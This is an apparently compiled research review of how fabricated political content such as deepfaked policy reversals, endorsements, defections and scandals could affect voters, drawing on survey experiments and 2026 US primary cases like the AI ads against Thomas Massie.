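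Slothuus and Bisgaard's *Party over Pocketbook?* found a limit that did not appear in the earlier Danish reversals. In spring 2018, Danish public employees were in a bitter dispute over pay, and the local government employers threatened to lock out 250,000 of them. A Liberal mayor chaired the employers' organisation when it announced the lockout, and a Social Democrat took over the next day. The researchers could therefore truthfully present the employers' position as coming from either party. They surveyed 1,628 public employees who supported one of the two parties or its allies.

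Social Democratic employees' support for the unions' demands was 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the questions didn't mention a party. It fell to 0.72 when the questions linked the employers' position to the Social Democrats and rose to 0.84 when they linked it to the Liberals. But very few people changed sides. Linking the position to the Social Democrats mainly reduced the share who backed the demands in the strongest terms, which was 9%, compared with 32% when the position was linked to the Liberals.

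In 2010 and 2011, Danish voters heard their party argue for cuts in a national debate, and many changed sides. In 2018, Danish employees read a few mentions of their party's position while their unions campaigned hard against it, and most only softened their views. A fake would be closer to the 2018 case in how much of it people see.

### What a change of position costs the leader

The results so far concern opinion on policies, but whether supporters think less of a leader who breaks with the party also matters in an election. McClellan tested this in *Understanding Political Leaders* with a large, nationally representative survey experiment in January 2020 on Democrats who supported Biden and Republicans who supported Trump. It covered ten issues on which the politician and his party disagreed. The supporters sided with the politician on all ten.

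People who learned about these positions also felt less warmly towards the politician and were less likely to say they would vote for him. This penalty grew when they learned about more than one such position. When the text left out the politicians' personal appeals, opinion moved less and the penalty was larger. In a separate study of the Democratic primary candidates, Biden's supporters withdrew support when they learned he had broken with the party line, but supporters of Bernie Sanders, who was already known for disagreeing with the party, did not.

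This suggests that the main electoral danger of a fabricated reversal may be the damage to the leader it depicts. Like a scandal, the fabrication could help someone who wanted to hurt a candidate, even if no supporter adopted the invented policy.

Voters don't always penalize a reversal, however. In *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, Guisinger (2021) ran a survey experiment before and after Trump's 2017 trip to China. His followers reacted strongly to his cues on trade, but not to accusations that he had gone back on his promise to protect American industry against China. An accusation from someone else is weaker than seeing the politician take the new position, which may explain why her result differs from McClellan's. The difference also makes it hard to estimate how many votes a politician would lose to a fabricated reversal.

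### Where leaders' influence runs out

If loyalty distorted people's reasoning, supporters who believed a fake would be hard to reach with facts. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested for this distortion in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. More than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden each gave their opinion on five issues. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither.

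In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), for example, some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report found that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some also read that Trump supported waterboarding. Learning their leader's position changed people's opinions, as in earlier research, but the arguments changed them by about the same amount whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reproduced the main result in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and it held up under additional checks.

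People therefore seem to treat a cue and an argument as separate pieces of information and add them together. This helps fact-checkers, because supporters who hear their leader's position still listen to others. But if the effects add up, arguing against the invented policy would not remove the effect of the fake cue. To remove it, people would have to learn that the leader never took the position.

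The experiment is less reassuring about real politics than it first appears. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that the leaders' positions were presented without the justifications and talking points that partisan media would normally add. A fake would usually lack that support too, at least at first, while a leader's real change of position usually comes with it, so the experiment may be a better guide to fakes than to real reversals.

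Detailed information about a policy may also weaken a cue, though the evidence is mixed. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear policy information made people less likely to follow their party, but encouraging them to think harder did not. Agadjanian found that extra information barely reduced Trump's or Obama's influence, so information may be less effective against a named leader's cue than against a party label.

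Voters are also more resistant on issues they care about. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 Americans to rate the importance of 20 issues before the 2018 midterm elections. After the vote, the same people gave their opinions on the issues, some of which came with a liberal or conservative statement of Trump's position. The researchers scored each answer as 1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for "don't know".

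Telling Republicans that Trump held the liberal position moved their answers by 0.32 on issues they did not care about at all and by 0.22 on issues they cared about very much. Even the 0.22 effect is large, equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans switching from opposition to support. The two uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true difference may be smaller. Telling Republicans that Trump held the conservative position had weaker effects, ranging from 0.06 on the least important issues to 0.18 on the most important. Many Republicans probably already held the conservative view.

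People also resist more when they can easily tell whether a policy is left-wing or right-wing. Research described for LSE (2019) found that people followed their party in either direction on unfamiliar questions, such as whether a state should rely more on sales taxes or income taxes, but needed less guidance on abortion or unemployment benefits. Yet unemployment benefits were one of the two issues on which the Danish parties moved their supporters by 15 points. People who resist a party's new position when they read it in a survey can still come to accept it when the party campaigns for it.

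### From a real reversal to a fabricated one

A party that really changes its position repeats the new one for weeks. Its other politicians defend it, the press reports it, and anyone who doubts the first report can check it. A fake usually starts as a single message, and the leader can contradict it. The 15-point shift in Denmark is therefore a poor estimate of a fake's effect, even though it comes from the real world.

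A single news story seems to do far less. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, a 2025 article by Rasmus Skytte, tested the effect of party positions as they appear in ordinary reporting. According to the summary in *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, most people barely changed their policy views after reading them. Earlier experiments usually presented the party's position on its own, while a real story also includes detail about the policy.

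The best field evidence on a short clip of a leader comes from a YouTube advertising campaign in October 2021. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, made a 27-second video from real interviews in which Trump recommended the COVID-19 vaccine. They spent just under $100,000 showing it in 1,014 randomly chosen counties, where it reached 6 million people about twice each. Only 12% of those shown the video watched all of it.

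The average treated county recorded 103 more vaccinations than it otherwise would have, or about 104,000 across all treated counties. That is 1.7 for every 100 people reached, which would be a large effect for any advert. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with an effect of only two vaccinations per county. The video was also genuine, so Trump had no reason to deny it.

The formula gives a rough estimate of a fake's effect. Suppose a fabricated statement moves the supporters who believe it by 8 points on the policy, and 40% of those who see it believe it, about the share who believed the invented scandals in Barari and colleagues' experiment. Opinion then moves by 3.2 points among supporters who see it. If one supporter in ten sees it, opinion across the party moves by about a third of a point, before any denial or fading of the effect. The Danish parties moved their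 supporters' opinions by more than 40 times as much.

Even the 40% may be too high. A reversal is surprising because it contradicts what people know about the leader, which also gives them a reason to doubt it. Trump's record of taking both sides made statements in either direction believable, but most leaders' records would not.

A denial should also be unusually effective here, because the leader is the best authority on their own views and the supporters who would follow the fake are people who listen to the leader. A denial works less well if it comes late or reaches few of the people who saw the fake. It would also be less convincing from a politician who has often changed position, and a local candidate may struggle to get news coverage for a denial.

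### The voters and issues most at risk

Strong partisans, admirers of the leader and people who know little about politics are the easiest to sway on policy. Nemčok and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that strongly attached partisans respond more to cues about an unpopular reform, while weakly attached ones adjust later. A fake that the leader denies within a few days would therefore mostly influence people who were going to vote for the party anyway. It might change their opinion of one policy, but probably not their vote.

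Voters are most vulnerable to fakes on unfamiliar or technical issues, where few of them know their party's position. A false statement on such an issue is also easier to believe, since it doesn't contradict anything they remember. But few people choose a candidate in a general election because of an obscure tax proposal.

That reasoning doesn't apply to referendums and ballot measures, where people vote on the policy itself. Kalla and Broockman found that even ordinary campaigning changes votes in these contests. A believable fake of a party leader backing the other side of a measure could change votes without supporters having to abandon their party.

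## Endorsements and defections

An endorsement bears directly on the choice of candidate, unlike a change of position on a policy. The effect a fake endorsement could have depends on how voters respond to real ones, and on whether politicians who break with their own side take their supporters with them or lose them.

### Why a surprising endorsement carries more information

The theory goes back to Calvert's 1985 model of how a rational person should use imperfect advice. Calvert showed that an adviser with a known bias can be more useful than a neutral one, because a recommendation that goes against the bias is the kind most likely to change the listener's mind. Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. For instance, a president has good reason to reconsider an attack when the most hawkish adviser opposes it.

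The same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose a voter knows little about a candidate and gives her a 30% chance of being acceptable, meaning honest and competent enough to vote for. An ally from the candidate's party endorses 95% of the party's acceptable candidates and 85% of its unacceptable ones. An opponent from the other party endorses 10% of the acceptable candidates and 2% of the unacceptable ones.

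If 300 of 1,000 such candidates are acceptable, the ally endorses 285 of those and 595 of the others, so a candidate the ally endorses has a 32% chance of being acceptable (285 in 880). The opponent endorses 30 acceptable candidates and 14 unacceptable ones, so a candidate the opponent endorses has a 68% chance (30 in 44).

| Endorser | Chance before | Chance after an endorsement | Chance after a refusal |
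|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 30% | 32% | 12.5% |
| Opponent | 30% | 68% | 28% |

Only the ratio between the two rates matters. The ally is 1.1 times as likely to endorse an acceptable candidate as an unacceptable one, so the endorsement is almost worthless as evidence. The opponent is five times as likely, so the voter learns a lot from the endorsement even though the opponent endorses fewer than one candidate in twenty. The last column covers defections. An ally's refusal to endorse hurts a candidate far more than the same ally's endorsement helps, because hardly anyone expects the refusal.

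These numbers are invented, and they describe a voter who knows which side the endorser is on and wants the same things from a candidate as the endorser does. If the two want different things, the result can reverse. For example, a Republican who mainly wants a loyal Republican will treat praise from a Democrat as a warning.

*The Persuasion Effects of Political Endorsements* (Boudreau) reviews models and experiments on when people trust an endorser. In a model by Lupia and McCubbins, voters follow endorsers who probably know the facts and share their interests. An endorser with opposing interests can also persuade them if lying carries a heavy penalty or someone is likely to check. Lupia and McCubbins tested this by paying people to guess coin tosses they couldn't see, with advice from another participant, the informant. People followed informants who profited from correct guesses. They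 followed informants with opposing interests about as much when those informants faced a heavy penalty for lying, and ignored informants who hadn't seen the coin.

A politician who crosses party lines to endorse a candidate risks their career, which helps make the endorsement credible. Someone who fakes a clip of such an endorsement takes no such risk, but viewers who think it is genuine will still give it the credibility of the politician it shows.

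### What newspaper endorsements did to readers

Newspapers are a good test of the theory because readers know their leanings and each endorsement has a publication date. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, built a model in which each paper has some private evidence about which presidential candidate is better. The paper endorses the Democrat if the evidence in the Democrat's favour passes the paper's own threshold, which is low for a left-leaning paper and high for a right-leaning one. Readers know the threshold but see only the endorsement. When a paper endorses the Democrat, their estimate of how much better the Democrat is rises by

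k × φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

Here p is the threshold, in standard deviations of the newspaper's evidence. φ(p) is the height of the standard bell curve at p, and Φ(p) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of p. The multiplier k is larger when readers know little about the candidates and smaller when the newspaper's information is poor.

The formula gives 0.06k for an endorsement from a paper that leans two standard deviations to the left, 0.80k for one from a neutral paper, and 2.37k for one from a paper two standard deviations to the right. The last value is about 40 times the first.

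The model also implies that the same endorsement should move more votes when the candidates are ideologically close. Readers weigh a candidate's quality against the distance between the candidate's views and their own, so if the candidates are far apart, a small gain in perceived quality will win over few people. A surprising endorsement should therefore matter more in a party primary than in a contest between a Democrat and a Republican.

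Knight and Chiang tested the model on daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns, with 32,014 people who had named the newspaper they read most often. They compared each paper's readers before and after its endorsement. People tend to choose papers they agree with, so comparing different papers' readers would prove little. They inferred each paper's leaning from its owner and its readers' earlier preferences.

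Readers became more likely to support the candidate their paper endorsed, but endorsements from extremely biased papers had little or no influence. Moderate voters moved more than others. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), expected endorsements changed the preferences of less than 1% of readers, and surprising ones up to 3%. In 2000, the New York Times' endorsement of Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News' endorsement of George W. Bush had the least effect, according to Brown University (2011). The surprising endorsements by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times had the most.

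The theory predicts the right direction, but endorsements moved only a few readers in a hundred, far less than the jump from 30% to 68% in the example. Most voters already know a lot about presidential candidates, and quality is only one reason to vote for somebody. The estimates for individual newspapers are rough because only 12% of the sample answered after their paper had published its endorsement.

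Knight and Chiang also cite Ladd and Lenz, who found that British newspapers' changes of endorsement between the 1992 and 1997 elections had large effects on readers. A newspaper dropping the party it used to back is probably the closest thing to a defection whose effect researchers have measured in a real election.

### When the endorser is one of the voter's own

The largest effect comes from Nakuru County in Kenya, where politics has long divided along ethnic lines between the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin. In *Increasing Intergroup Trust*, Arriola, Choi and Gichohi played 1,806 people a simulated radio news report about a campaign for county governor. In most versions, a local politician endorsed the candidate at a rally. Both men were fictitious. The researchers varied their surnames, which in Kenya often reveal a person's ethnicity, and over 90% of listeners correctly identified both men's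 groups afterwards.

When someone from the other ethnic group endorsed a candidate from that group, 43% of listeners said they were at least somewhat likely to vote for him. That share rose to 59% when someone from the listener's own group endorsed the same candidate, close to the 63% for a candidate from the listener's own group who had no endorsement.

This supports Calvert only in part. When a politician from the rival group endorses your group's candidate, that is also unexpected, but it barely changed anything (66%, compared with 63% without an endorsement). Listeners moved when the endorser belonged to their own group and backed someone they would normally expect him to oppose. Trust in the endorser accounted for an estimated share of over 60% of the effect on voting intentions, though that estimate rests on strong assumptions. In a country divided by party instead of ethnicity, the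 equivalent endorser is a defector from the listener's own party.

The 16-point effect is probably close to a maximum, because listeners knew nothing else about the candidate, heard no criticism of him, and answered straight away. The effect was somewhat smaller in rural areas, which had seen worse ethnic violence after the 2007 election, although the difference could be due to chance.

American evidence on party lines is less encouraging for the theory. In a survey experiment by McDermott, which Boudreau describes, participants read about an invented House race in which the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, endorsed the Democrat, the Republican or nobody. Its endorsement of the Democrat made liberals more likely to support him and conservatives less likely. Under the theory, its endorsement of the Republican should have been the informative one, but it had no effect on his support.

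Boudreau points out that participants may have found a union endorsement of a Republican unrealistic, and that McDermott didn't check whether they knew the AFL-CIO leans left. Similarly, a fabricated cross-party endorsement won't surprise voters who don't know the endorser's politics, and those who do may not believe it.

Endorsements matter most when voters have little other information. Boudreau and two colleagues studied local elections in San Francisco. In a city council race, voters who knew little about local politics and saw no endorsements chose candidates almost without regard to ideology. In the mayoral race, Democrats who learned that their party had endorsed a candidate were significantly more likely to choose that candidate, even one whose views differed somewhat from their own.

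### Endorsements that cost a candidate votes

People also use endorsements to decide what to vote against. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated propositions about car insurance. Lupia's exit poll, another study in Boudreau's review, found that poorly informed voters who knew which propositions the insurance industry had sponsored voted much like well-informed ones, by opposing what the industry wanted.

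Arceneaux and Kolodny found the same thing in a field experiment on two competitive races for the Pennsylvania state assembly. A well-known liberal group had endorsed the Democratic candidates, and it let the researchers randomly choose which voters it would tell. Republicans who heard about the endorsement became less likely to support the Democrat, especially those who knew least about politics. Democrats hardly moved, since 78% of them supported the candidate without hearing about it, and the group may well have hurt its own candidates.

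Donald Trump's endorsement seems to have a similar effect in general elections. In October 2022 researchers asked 1,346 Americans how likely they were to vote for Terry Mitchell, an invented Republican candidate for Congress. Mitchell held either the usual Republican positions on tax, health care and immigration or the opposite ones. Participants also read that Trump had endorsed him, that Trump would not endorse him, or nothing about Trump.

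Trump's endorsement lowered Democrats' likelihood of voting for Mitchell by 11 points. It raised Republicans' by 5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall effect was a loss of about 4 points, but this is only suggestive because the sample was small. When Mitchell held positions closer to the Democrats', the endorsement raised his support among Republicans by 11 points. This fits the theory, because the endorsement gives Republicans more information about a candidate whose views make them doubt him.

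Trump's refusal to endorse had almost no effect in any group, although by the arithmetic above an ally's refusal should do the most harm. Participants may not have taken it as a rejection, since party leaders stay out of many races. An outright condemnation might have had more effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

The same pattern appears in real elections. Ballard, Hassell and Heseltine found that Trump's endorsements reduced the endorsed Republicans' chances in the 2018 congressional elections. The endorsements increased donations to the candidates, but increased donations to their opponents more. Trump chose whom to endorse, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

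A faked endorsement can therefore work as an attack. A platform that checks only for fake endorsements meant to help will miss a clip in which an unpopular figure endorses a candidate. Voters may learn more from such a clip in a primary, where every candidate has the same party label, than in a general election, where the label already gives them most of this information.

### Whether supporters follow a defector

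When a politician turns on their own leader, people who liked both must decide whom to blame. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the leader is good and 80% sure that the politician is sincere. A sincere politician would condemn 2% of good leaders and 30% of bad ones. An insincere one, who wants money or attention, would condemn 30% of either kind.

Once the politician condemns the leader, the voter should be about 70% sure that the leader is good and only 39% sure that the politician is sincere. Trust in both falls, but trust in the defector falls twice as much. If the voter had started out 99% sure of the leader, that confidence would fall only to 96%, and confidence in the defector would fall to 23%. So a leader's strongest admirers should be the quickest to turn on a defector, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

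The 2026 Republican primaries look much like this. NPR's *Endorsed by Trump, Ed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie* (2026) lists several incumbents who crossed Trump and then lost. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who voted to convict Trump in his 2021 impeachment trial, came third in his primary. In Indiana, all but one of the Republican state senators who blocked Trump's redistricting plan lost to candidates he endorsed.

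Thomas Massie, a Kentucky congressman since 2012, had pushed for the release of the Jeffrey Epstein files and denounced the war in Iran, according to PBS's *Trump-backed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie in GOP primary*. He lost to Ed Gallrein, Trump's choice, by 55% to 45% (Bloomberg Government, *Massie's Kentucky Loss Extends Trump Purge of Republican Critics*, 2026).

These results don't measure the penalty for defecting. Trump endorsed a challenger in each race, and Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026) called Massie's the most expensive House primary in history. Some voters may have forgiven Massie but followed Trump's endorsement, or seen more of Gallrein's side on television. Massie still won 45% of the vote, so a defector can keep a large following. The result doesn't show whether Massie's criticism lowered anyone's opinion of Trump, because voters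 were choosing between Massie and Gallrein.

Polls about other well-known breaks with a leader or party are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Elon Musk and Marjorie Taylor Greene fell out with Trump after supporting him, some prominent Republicans backed Kamala Harris in 2024, and several Conservative MPs have joined Reform UK. When a defector becomes less popular among former allies, the leader's counter-attack may have caused more of the drop than the defection did, and the drop doesn't show whether anyone changed their vote. An MP may also join Reform because local voters have already moved that way, in which case Reform's gains would be a cause of the defection rather than a result.

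The closest experiments tested leaders who depart from their party's views, not allies who abandon a leader. McClellan found that Trump's and Biden's supporters sided with their leader on such issues but felt less warmly towards him. In PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic leader in the House, hurt her reputation without making Americans any more favourable to the Capitol riot. If voters treat a defector the same way, a fabricated defection will mostly damage the person it depicts.

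### Fabricated endorsements

Fake endorsements are older than generative AI. In 2016 a made-up text story that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump spread widely on Facebook. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, Terry Gou, founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to back a candidate in a fake recording. Both endorsements would have been informative to anyone who believed them, because Francis had criticised Trump's plan for a border wall and Gou had been the candidate's rival before withdrawing from the race.

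It is hard to tell afterwards whether such a story changed votes. Even if a survey found that Trump voters were more likely to believe the story about the Pope, the story might not have won them over, since people who already liked Trump had more reason to believe it.

During the 2024 US campaign, Trump's own account reposted AI-made images that appeared to show Taylor Swift endorsing him (Wack and Parry 2025, *Synthetic Diversity*). Wack and Parry note that researchers have mostly studied deepfakes that attack someone, and that fakes that make a candidate more appealing are now called "softfakes".

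Some studies use faked endorsements to test how well people detect deepfakes, but don't measure whether the fakes change the votes of people who believe them. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), for example, includes a faked clip of Jeremy Corbyn, a former leader of Britain's Labour Party, supporting the Conservative Boris Johnson as prime minister.

*Measuring the Effects of Deepfakes on Voting*, a presentation by Peloquin-Skulski, Feizi and colleagues, gives the design and predictions of an experiment to measure the effect on votes, but no findings. The experiment uses AI-generated images and videos of presidents with a candidate, then asks participants whether they thought the event really took place. The researchers predicted that an endorsement would help the candidate among the president's own party, and that it would have the least effect as text, more as an image and the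 most as a video. Barari and colleagues' evidence that text, audio and video are about equally credible is a reason to doubt that video will have the most effect.

Wack and Parry ran an experiment with invented supporters instead of a famous endorser. The Cape Independence movement wants South Africa's Western Cape province to secede and draws most of its support from White residents. Some groups in the movement have used AI to create non-White advocates. Wack and Parry recreated one of the movement's ads with AI-generated presenters who were Black, White or people of colour (a separate official category in South Africa). They randomly assigned participants to see one of the presenters or no video, and analysed answers from 875 people in the province.

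Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the movement and estimated how many of 100 residents would vote for independence. Among those who saw no video, warmth averaged 65 out of 100 for White participants, 42 for people of colour and 31 for Black participants. Matching the avatar's ethnicity to the participant's made no measurable difference across the whole sample.

Black participants who saw the Black avatar gave higher estimates of public support than those who saw another avatar. They also felt somewhat warmer towards the movement, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both differences are about seven points out of 100, by a rough conversion of the published coefficients. They come from one subgroup in a study with many comparisons, so the real effects may be smaller.

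Half of the videos carried a note that AI tools had made them, but the note made no measurable difference to support. The average viewer already thought it fairly likely that the video was AI-made. People who knew more about AI were more likely to suspect it, but that gap shrank when the avatar shared their ethnicity. This suggests that an invented supporter can work without fooling people about how the video was made. It may be enough for viewers to think that people like them support the cause.

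A related experiment by Boudreau shows why that impression could matter. Participants answered maths problems after hearing a trustworthy endorser's correct answer. When they also saw poll results favouring a wrong answer, those weaker at maths tended to follow the poll.

If a faked endorsement had the same exposure and belief rates as the fabricated scandal in the earlier example (10% and 40%), 40,000 of a million voters would believe it. If it moved 3% of them, the rate Knight and Chiang found for the most surprising newspapers, it would shift 1,200 votes before any of the effect faded. With the 16-point effect from Kenya, it would shift 6,400.

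The newspaper figure is a better guide to races between famous candidates, and the Kenyan figure is a better guide to races between candidates most voters have never heard of. The newspaper figure may be too low for people who notice an endorsement, because it is an average over all readers, some of whom probably never saw it. But 40% may be too high for a surprising fake. Washington University in St. Louis reports that in Barari and colleagues' experiments, 89% of respondents correctly identified a deepfake of Trump resigning, compared with 21% for one of Hillary Clinton criticising a tax plan.

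### The Massie ads

The clearest recent case of fabricated disloyalty comes from a Republican congressional primary in Kentucky. WVXU's *AI deepfake ads attack Massie and Gallrein in Northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026) describes an ad from MAGA KY, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on an election but can't coordinate with a candidate). The ad shows an AI-generated version of Republican congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, two left-wing Democratic members of Congress, and checking into a hotel with them. Small white text at the bottom describes the ad as satirical and AI-made.

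About a month earlier, a PAC supporting Massie had run its own AI video, in which Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL, flees a Trump rally and deserts Trump on a battlefield. The video carried no apparent AI disclosure. Both sides were competing to look closer to Trump. Other pro-Massie spots featured an AI-generated elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

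The hotel scene shows an invented affair, but its political point is that Massie is on the Democrats' side. It therefore works more like the endorsement in Pennsylvania that put Republicans off a candidate than like a scandal. Viewers can get that impression without believing the affair happened. Massie really had voted against Trump's 2025 tax legislation and criticised the war, so some viewers may only have seen a cruder version of what they already thought.

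Before the vote, Massie said the ad was so ridiculous that it could backfire. TheWrap's *Thomas Massie Says He Lost Republican Primary Over $25 Million MAGA Campaign* reports that he told NBC afterwards that the AI videos had been "very effective on the boomers" and that he had won younger voters overwhelmingly. According to The Washington Times (2026), Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study ageing and deception at the University of Florida, thought his worry about older viewers had some basis.

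Even if Massie did badly among older voters, the ad may not have been the reason. Older voters may already have liked Trump more than younger voters did, or watched more campaign television. A losing candidate also has a motive to blame trickery. A 55–45 result would have been reversed only if more than five in every hundred voters had switched sides.

The hotel ad may have cost Massie some votes, but it is unlikely to have cost him the seat. To do that, it would have needed more than twice the 2.3-point effect that Hewitt and colleagues found for 2018 ads for lower offices, averaged across the whole electorate, including people who never saw it. MAGA KY had also spent $4.5 million on attack ads against Massie since the previous summer, and he put the total spending against him at $20 million to $25 million.

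A 2025 Kentucky law on synthetic media in elections lets a candidate ask a court to stop an ad that lacks a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure, but it doesn't ban deepfakes of candidates. If the Cape Independence result carries over, a disclosure will do little to weaken an ad like this one, because viewers can know that a scene is artificial and still accept what it implies.

### What nobody has tested

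No published experiment seems to have shown voters a fabricated endorsement in which a real politician from their own party backs a rival, recorded who believed it, and then measured how they would vote. The Kenyan experiment measured voting intentions, but for fictitious politicians. Wack and Parry tested AI-made presenters who weren't public figures, and measured warmth towards a movement rather than voting intentions.

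Researchers also don't seem to have tested a fabricated defection that the politician then denies. A real defector keeps making their case while the leader attacks them, whereas a politician falsely reported to have defected can say they never left, and the leader has good reason to back them up. Some supporters might still wonder why the rumour seemed plausible, so an experiment would have to measure the politician's reputation as well as votes.

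Researchers could learn part of the answer without deceiving anyone, because genuine cross-party endorsements by state legislators, mayors and retired politicians often get little coverage. A study could tell a random subset of the endorser's supporters about the endorsement, then ask all of them what they think of the endorser and the candidate, and how they plan to vote. That would show whether supporters who believe a defection happened follow the defector or turn on them.

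## Scandals and extreme statements

A fabricated scandal attacks the politician's own reputation, unlike a fabricated endorsement, which exploits someone else's. The damage should be greatest among people who liked the politician, because their ratings have further to fall. On a 0-to-100 feeling thermometer, a voter who rates a senator at 80 can drop by 80 points, while one who rates her at 5 can drop by only 5. But supporters are also the most inclined to dismiss the story.

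A fabricated scandal may also affect people who don't believe it. Someone who sees through a fake clip of a politician making a cruel joke may still feel a little distaste the next time that politician appears, whereas someone who sees through a fake endorsement has no reason to think differently of the candidate. Some experiments suggest that people who doubt a fake do think worse of its target, but the formula for votes moved leaves them out. In the earlier example, a fabricated scandal moved 1,200 votes before any fading, all among the 40,000 people who believed it. If it also shifted support by one point, an invented figure, among the 60,000 who saw it and didn't believe it, it would move another 600 votes.

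### What real scandals do to a politician's supporters

A fake that people believe should do roughly what a real scandal does, at least until someone exposes it. *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020) reviews research that found real scandals lower opinions of the politicians involved and of their parties.

The evidence on gaffes (careless or offensive remarks) is weaker. Support for Mitt Romney fell in 2012 after a secretly filmed video showed him describing 47% of Americans as dependants who would vote for Barack Obama no matter what. Howard Dean's 2004 presidential campaign declined after broadcasters replayed his scream at a rally. Neither case shows that the gaffe caused the decline, and Dean had already finished third in the Iowa caucuses when he screamed.

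A politician's own voters are good at explaining bad news away, and according to the same review, partisans can hold on to an opinion even when the evidence against it is clear. Redlawsk and colleagues found in 2010 that this probably has a limit, an "affective tipping point" beyond which people stop defending the politician. If so, a first scandal may reduce a politician's standing among supporters very little, and a similar one later may reduce it much more. McClellan's experiment on leaders who broke with their party fits this pattern, since supporters penalized leaders more when they learned of more than one break. A fabricated scandal would then do the most harm to a politician whose real scandals have already weakened supporters' loyalty.

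Whether those supporters switch parties or abstain depends on the electoral system. Dobber and colleagues cite Rekker and Rosema's finding that voters in multi-party countries are more likely to switch to another party they were already considering than to stay at home. A fake scandal about a Dutch Christian Democrat would therefore mostly help neighbouring parties. In a US general election, the only serious alternative is usually the opposing candidate, so a disgusted supporter may be more likely to abstain, which reduces the candidate's margin by half as much as a switch.

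### Faked statements compared with genuine ones

Dobber and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on how a deepfake affects opinions of a politician. In October 2019 they showed 278 Dutch people a thirteen-second video of a leading Christian Democrat. For one group, the last five seconds were a deepfake in which he appeared to joke about Christ's crucifixion. The control group saw the original interview.

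People who saw the fake liked the politician less, but their opinion of his party didn't change overall. The researchers had expected Christians, about half of the participants, to mind the joke most. Opinions of the party did fall among some Christians, but in a much smaller subgroup than the researchers had predicted. The study split 278 people into four groups of about 70, so that subgroup result could easily be chance.

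Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2021, with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026) describes the design in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a manipulated one and answered questions three times within a week. The American fake was the Pelosi clip, in which she seemed to sympathise with the people who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, making an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

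In both countries, participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches but still rated the politicians lower after watching the fakes. Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politician. People who disliked Pelosi or Buma beforehand barely changed their ratings, which were already near the bottom.

Among Americans who saw the Pelosi clip twice, the second viewing lowered her ratings further without making the clip more believable. This is what one would expect if the damage comes from an emotional reaction rather than from belief. Alternatively, a minority who did believe the clip could account for much of the drop, even though believability was low on average.

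Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. The effect of a clip that people see once or twice is therefore close to zero after a few days, and a fake would have to appear shortly before the vote to matter. Attack ads are different, because voters may see them every evening for a month. The clips also had small visual flaws, used voice actors instead of the real voices, and showed the politicians saying things that contradicted everything people knew about them. A subtler fake might convince more people, but it would also give supporters less to be angry about.

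Viewers can also pick up a false belief from a video they don't find credible. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a social media post with a video of European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. One group saw an authentic video, a second saw the same video with a misleading caption, a third saw a "cheapfake" (a video altered with ordinary editing), and a fourth a deepfake. The three misleading versions supported the same false claim.

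Participants gave both the cheapfake and the deepfake low credibility ratings, yet both left people with a false belief about her. Weikmann and colleagues argue that people judge a clip's credibility quickly but can form beliefs later from what they remember. A viewer may recall the scene and forget that it came from a dubious post. People also form beliefs about the world from television dramas they know to be fiction.

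Only the deepfake made people think worse of von der Leyen as a politician. The reason may be what the video showed more than the use of AI. The cheapfake strengthened the false claim in the caption, while the deepfake showed her making the claim herself.

### Why studies disagree about video and text

Those three experiments compared fake video with real video, so they can't show whether the same accusation in writing would have done as much harm. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) made that comparison with 2,085 people. Some saw faked videos that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal, and others got only a text version. The videos, but not the text, substantially damaged the politician's reputation, changing people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. It made no difference whether the video was a deepfake or made with simpler editing.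 A journalist's fact-check reduced the harm and in some cases removed it.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a more mixed result from Gillian Murphy and colleagues, who tested 443 people in Ireland. Each participant read or watched a plausible, damaging, made-up story. The stories targeted Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The researchers then asked whether people remembered the event. Of those who read the story as text, 6% said they did, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a more polished video.

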